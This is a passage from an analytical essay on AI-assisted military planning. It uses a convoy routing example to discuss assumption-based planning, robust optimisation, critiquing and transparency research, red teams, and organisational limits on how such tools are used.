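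RAND also defines assumptions more broadly than military doctrine does. Dewar and colleagues treat any statement that could change as an assumption, however good the evidence for it. The joint planning manual of 2011, as quoted in Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011), gave verified locations of friendly and enemy forces as an example of facts. But a correct record can become outdated, as the target record for the school in Minab did, and software may keep using a location long after somebody verified it. The broader definition is therefore safer for software.

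RAND applied the method to a draft of Army doctrine and found 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the draft and eight implicit. Among the examples that Dewar and colleagues give, only the implicit assumptions were arguably important by their definition. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective. The doctrine would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

It is much less clear how often the method prevents failures. Dewar reports that all the main US armed services and at least two foreign militaries have used it, along with companies and universities. In late 2000 the method showed a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth, but the market fell before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar accepts that prevented surprises are difficult to count. The 1993 report says the general test of a planning method is whether planners find it useful.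 This is a weak test, because planners may find a method useful even if it misses the assumption that ruins their plan.

The method also takes time. It grew out of plans that looked up to 30 years ahead, and Dewar and colleagues think it helps most near the top of an organisation. A brigade with six hours could manage only a short version. Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 important assumptions would clearly be too many, yet a planning tool might use that many numbers. They want the leadership involved if the staff has to shorten the list, so that a junior planner doesn't drop an important assumption unnoticed. Signposts can also fail, since an opponent may fake one or the warning may come too late to act on.

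### Finding the value that changes the decision

Software can help the staff decide which numbers are load-bearing. Sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs to see what happens, is most useful as a search for the value at which the decision changes. If the bridge takes a truck every *t* minutes, the last of the 27 trucks sent that way arrives 60 + 26*t* minutes after midnight. Sending all forty trucks through the hills takes 297 minutes, so the two plans tie when

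60 + 26*t* = 297, which gives *t* ≈ 9.1

The split plan misses the 06:00 deadline once *t* is above about 11.5. The engineers may not know whether the interval is six minutes or seven, but the choice is the same either way. They only have to say whether it could be longer than nine minutes, which is much easier.

Changing one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. If the bridge takes a truck every nine minutes, the split convoy arrives at 04:54. If the bridge is as expected but loading finishes 90 minutes late, the convoy arrives at 05:06. If both happen, it arrives at 06:24. A planner who ran only one of the first two tests would think the plan had an hour to spare.

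Testing combinations of inputs soon takes too long. If a plan uses 300 numbers and each run takes a second, changing them one at a time takes five minutes. Testing each of the 44,850 pairs once would take about twelve and a half hours, longer than the brigade has between receiving its order and delivering the supplies. A staff could test only the pairs that involve the ten or so most influential numbers, but this may miss two inputs that look harmless separately and are dangerous together.

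The result also depends on the range of values the analyst tries. Someone who tries only five, six and seven minutes for the bridge will report that this time doesn't affect the choice between the two plans.

### The price of a robust plan

Robust optimisation makes the range part of the search. The planner specifies an uncertainty set, which is the collection of input values that the plan must be able to handle, and doesn't have to say how likely each value is. For the convoy, the program then looks for the number *n* of trucks to send over the bridge that solves

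min over *n*, max over *t* in *U* of the last arrival time

where *U* is the uncertainty set for the bridge interval. The table shows how the best plan changes as the set grows.

| Slowest bridge the plan must allow for | Trucks by bridge and hills | Last arrival if the interval is 6 minutes | Last arrival if it is 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 27 and 13 | 03:36 | 06:12 |
| 8 minutes | 22 and 18 | 03:51 | 05:12 |
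| 12 minutes | 16 and 24 | 04:09 | 04:09 |
| Bridge closed | 0 and 40 | 04:57 | 04:57 |

Allowing for a twelve-minute interval adds 33 minutes if the bridge turns out to be as good as expected, which seems a small delay. In the earlier simulation, the 16-truck plan would have arrived seven minutes later on average than the 27-truck plan, but it would never have missed the deadline, which the 27-truck plan missed in a tenth of the runs. Allowing for a closed bridge adds another 48 minutes, and a commander can't determine from the mathematics alone whether that is worthwhile.

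When many inputs are uncertain, preparing for the worst value of every one can require a lot of extra time or resources. Suppose the hill road has ten stretches, and each is equally likely to take 9 or 27 minutes. The drive takes 180 minutes on average, but a plan that prepares for the worst on every stretch must allow 270.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim addressed this problem in *The Price of Robustness* (2004) with a setting, Γ, for how many inputs may take their worst values at the same time. The price of robustness is how much worse the plan's score becomes as Γ rises. With Γ = 6, the plan allows 234 minutes for the hill road, so the added time is 54 minutes instead of 90. If the stretches vary independently, the drive takes longer than that only about 1 per cent of the time.

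Bertsimas and Sim also proved a general limit. If *n* inputs vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the chance of breaking a protected constraint is at most

e^(−Γ²/2*n*)

For the ten stretches this gives 17 per cent, so the limit is very cautious when there are few inputs. It is more useful for large problems. With 100 inputs, setting Γ to 30 keeps the chance at or below about 1.1 per cent. With 10,000 inputs, setting Γ to just 300, or 3 per cent of the inputs, gives the same limit, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

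Errors with a shared cause don't cancel out. If rain slows either all ten stretches or none of them, the drive takes 270 minutes half the time and 90 minutes the other half. The chance of exceeding the 234-minute allowance is then 50 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

### Many possible futures

Analysts using robust decision making, another method associated with RAND, compare plans across hundreds or thousands of possible futures instead of protecting against the worst case in a set. They look for what each plan's failures have in common, then change the plan and test it again. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would work across different futures.

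A small version for the convoy might combine four bridge intervals (6, 8, 10 and 12 minutes) with five loading delays (0, 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes), which makes 20 futures. The table shows how often each plan meets the deadline in all 20 futures and in the ten where the bridge interval is 6 or 8 minutes.

| Trucks by bridge and hills | All 20 futures | The 10 with a faster bridge |
|---|---|---|
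| 27 and 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 16 and 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 0 and 40 | 12 | 6 |

The 16-truck plan is clearly the best overall across the 20 futures. Its four failures all involve a two-hour loading delay, so the staff should probably assign more people to load trucks before spending more time on the bridge. The shared cause of these failures is the most useful result of the exercise, and a single score would not have shown it.

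The ranking also depends on which futures are included. Without the two slowest bridge intervals, the 27-truck plan comes first. Counting successes treats every future as equally likely, which is unrealistic, and none of the 20 includes a landslide on the hill road. An opponent makes the problem worse because it can choose the future that hurts the brigade most, so a patrol may need to be random as well as robust. Robust planning still requires assumptions, but it replaces a guess at one value with a guess at a range, which people can usually make more reliably.

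### Asking for the planner's own plan

These calculations help only if somebody doubts the recommendation enough to run them. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots tested the alternatives more thoroughly than the route already on the screen. An obvious remedy is to ask planners to make their own plan before they see the computer's.

The evidence for this is mixed. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design forced them to think, for example by making them decide before the advice appeared. The designs that reduced overreliance most were the least popular, so a company that sells planning tools has a reason to leave them out. However, the participants in that study were making choices about food. In the test of the enemy-planning program Weasel, working by hand first didn't seem to stop people from copying the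 program's omission.

Drafting two full plans also takes up time the tool was supposed to save. It would be quicker to ask each officer to write down a preferred road and one fact that would change their mind. An officer who wrote "unless the river is high" would at least have a reason to check the river before accepting the computer's route.

Another option is to have a person make the plan and the computer criticise it. For the convoy, the computer might warn that the split plan misses its deadline if the bridge interval is above 11.5 minutes, without recommending either road. The staff would keep its own view of the problem and still benefit from the computer's arithmetic.

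Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested a critic of this kind in 1999 with medical laboratory staff who were identifying antibodies in blood. Unlike the control group, staff who used it made no wrong identifications in cases its knowledge fully covered. Experts can agree on the right answer to an antibody test, but usually not on the right course of action. The US intelligence community is trying the approach on a less clear-cut problem. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes a research programme called REASON, which is meant to improve intelligence analysts' arguments by challenging their conclusions.

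A software critic can make errors, and it can also miss problems it has no rule for. If it has no rule about fuel quality, for example, it won't flag bad fuel, and a tired officer may take the lack of a warning as approval. It should therefore list what it checked as well as what it found. If it gives too many trivial warnings, people learn to click past them.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

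Planning tools can also display the reasons for a recommendation, which researchers call transparency. Mercado and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans and marked one as its first choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first level showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its projections and uncertainty.

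At each level of transparency, the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Performance, trust and the system's perceived usability all increased with transparency. Workload and response time did not rise, although earlier research had found that greater transparency increased both.

This result is encouraging, but the task favored the remedy. The participants had outside information and could catch the errors by noticing that it conflicted with the agent's reasons. A brigade staff with no information about the bridge can't find such a conflict. The agent was also wrong very often, which gives people good reason to stay alert. A tool that fails once in a hundred missions would be a harder test of the remedy.

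Reviews of this research are mostly favourable. Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, reviewed five studies, including the one by Mercado and colleagues, and reports that information about an agent's reasoning generally brought improvements. A 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir covered more studies and found promising effects on performance and awareness without added mental workload.

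But more information isn't always better. In another experiment, operators were less complacent when they could see an agent's reasoning, but adding details they found ambiguous made them more complacent again and reduced their performance. In a follow-up where operators knew more about their surroundings, seeing the reasoning had little effect on complacency. Designers also controlled the agents' explanations in these studies, whereas language models can invent theirs. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found such explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

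The wording of uncertainty matters too. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that shows a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. The second prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were and whether this one is similar. For the convoy, "on time in 900 of 1,000 simulated runs, using the engineers' estimate of the bridge" would be better than "90 per cent likely to arrive on time", because the commander would know whom to ask.

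### Red teams and competing drafts

A red team is a group whose job is to attack its own side's plan. It may play the opponent in a wargame or look for reasons the plan could fail. If software produced the plan, the red team should also have access to the simulator, so that it can change the enemy's behaviour and rerun the plan. For example, it could move the simulated artillery to cover the hill road to find out whether the recommendation relied on that road being safe.

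Outsiders are useful because they don't share the planners' habits. Dewar recommends showing them a list headed with a warning that it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. They tend to add something that seems obvious to them, and this exposes some of the most critical hidden assumptions. Critics probably help more if they really disagree with the plan. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups thought of better solutions when a member sincerely dissented than when someone played devil's advocate.

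A red team can succeed and still have no effect. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the opposing force and sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up command in protest. The organisers had some reason to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part in other events, but they ran the rest of the exercise as if the attack had not shown that the fleet was vulnerable.

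Planners leave some assumptions off the list because nobody wants to raise them. Dewar and colleagues call these suppressed assumptions. For example, planners of Army doctrine assumed that the Army would still be a separate service in 15 years. Dewar and colleagues recommend reviewing such assumptions occasionally, in private if necessary. A red team whose members depend on the commander for promotion may find such a review difficult.

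Language models make it easier to generate alternatives. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how planners at US Forces Japan used them in real campaign planning. The planners worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, through the Maven system, and experimented with other companies' models. They asked the models for different ways to define the command's roles and missions, then looked for where each one failed.

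Every version was clear and defensible, but each prioritized one role by giving another less weight. The planners concluded that no single definition would fit. They recommended that the commander accept three roles with separate missions and set priorities within each role. The models were useful here because their answers had different flaws, which revealed a conflict that the staff might have missed if it had asked for one answer and refined it.

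Denzel is one of these planners, and he gives no measurements or comparison with a staff that worked without AI. The disagreements he describes were between different framings of the problem, so his account doesn't show that using several companies' models works better than asking one model several times. Still, his main warning is convincing. Software can produce balanced plans so easily that a staff may brief one before anyone has decided which aim matters most. The commander still has to decide, for example, how many trucks to give up to avoid a late delivery, and redrafting the plan can't settle that.

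A brigade could use the same approach on a smaller scale by giving its brief to several models and listing every number or commitment that differs between their plans. As with repeated drafts from one model, the differences point to gaps in the brief. But models trained on similar text may well fill a gap with the same assumption, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

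### Limits on use and a record of assumptions

Whether anyone uses these methods depends on the organisation. Probasco and colleagues recommend five measures for commanders, and a 2025 report from CSET gives much the same list:

- Set criteria for when and where units may use a tool.
- Train its operators and test them before they use it.
- Certify units regularly.
- Appoint an officer in each unit who is responsible for AI safety.
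- Document failures and harms.

All five concern people rather than software. Probasco and colleagues compare the limits on use to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or loosen as conditions change. They want every deployment to be reversible. A brigade could, for example, stop using its route planner after a flood until someone has updated the map. They model the safety officer on the weapons and workplace safety officers that many units already have. They would also publish some incident reports so other armed forces could learn from them. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* adds that senior decision-makers should help test the systems they will rely on.

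The proposals are sensible, but CSET supports them by analogy with other safety programmes and cites no trial in which they reduced planning errors. They are also easy to abandon under pressure, as limits on use may have been in Israel. Probasco and colleagues cite reporting by +972 Magazine that Israel's targeting systems worked under extensive oversight before October 2023, and that people then stopped reviewing targets one by one. Israel's military disputes this in the case of Lavender.

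A record of assumptions is harder to ignore if each entry requires someone to act. For the bridge, the entry could record that the six-minute interval comes from the engineer platoon's commander, who last checked it at 20:00. It could also record that someone will count the trucks at 00:30, and that the staff should reconsider the plan if the interval is above nine minutes. The entry should also expire, so that the tool stops recommending the bridge until someone renews the estimate. If an expired entry blocked approval, someone would have to override it under their own name. By contrast, commanders in the war on Iran could reportedly approve strikes despite a warning.

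The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 make personnel responsible for how they develop, deploy and use it. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive in 2024, JSP 936, under which its main organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI. But some of the stricter rules do not cover planning tools. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not extend to systems that give commanders ranked courses of action. A commander who approves one of these courses of action is still answerable for it under ordinary military command, but that directive does not require anyone to test the tool that ranked it.

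Naming a responsible person doesn't give that person time to check. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to help prioritize targets and assemble strike packages. If one officer spent an hour checking each target, the work would take more than six years full-time. A commander can answer for so many decisions only by relying on other people's checks, so the record has to show who made each check and when. In the convoy example, the commander answers for choosing the bridge, and the engineer who supplied the six-minute figure answers for it.
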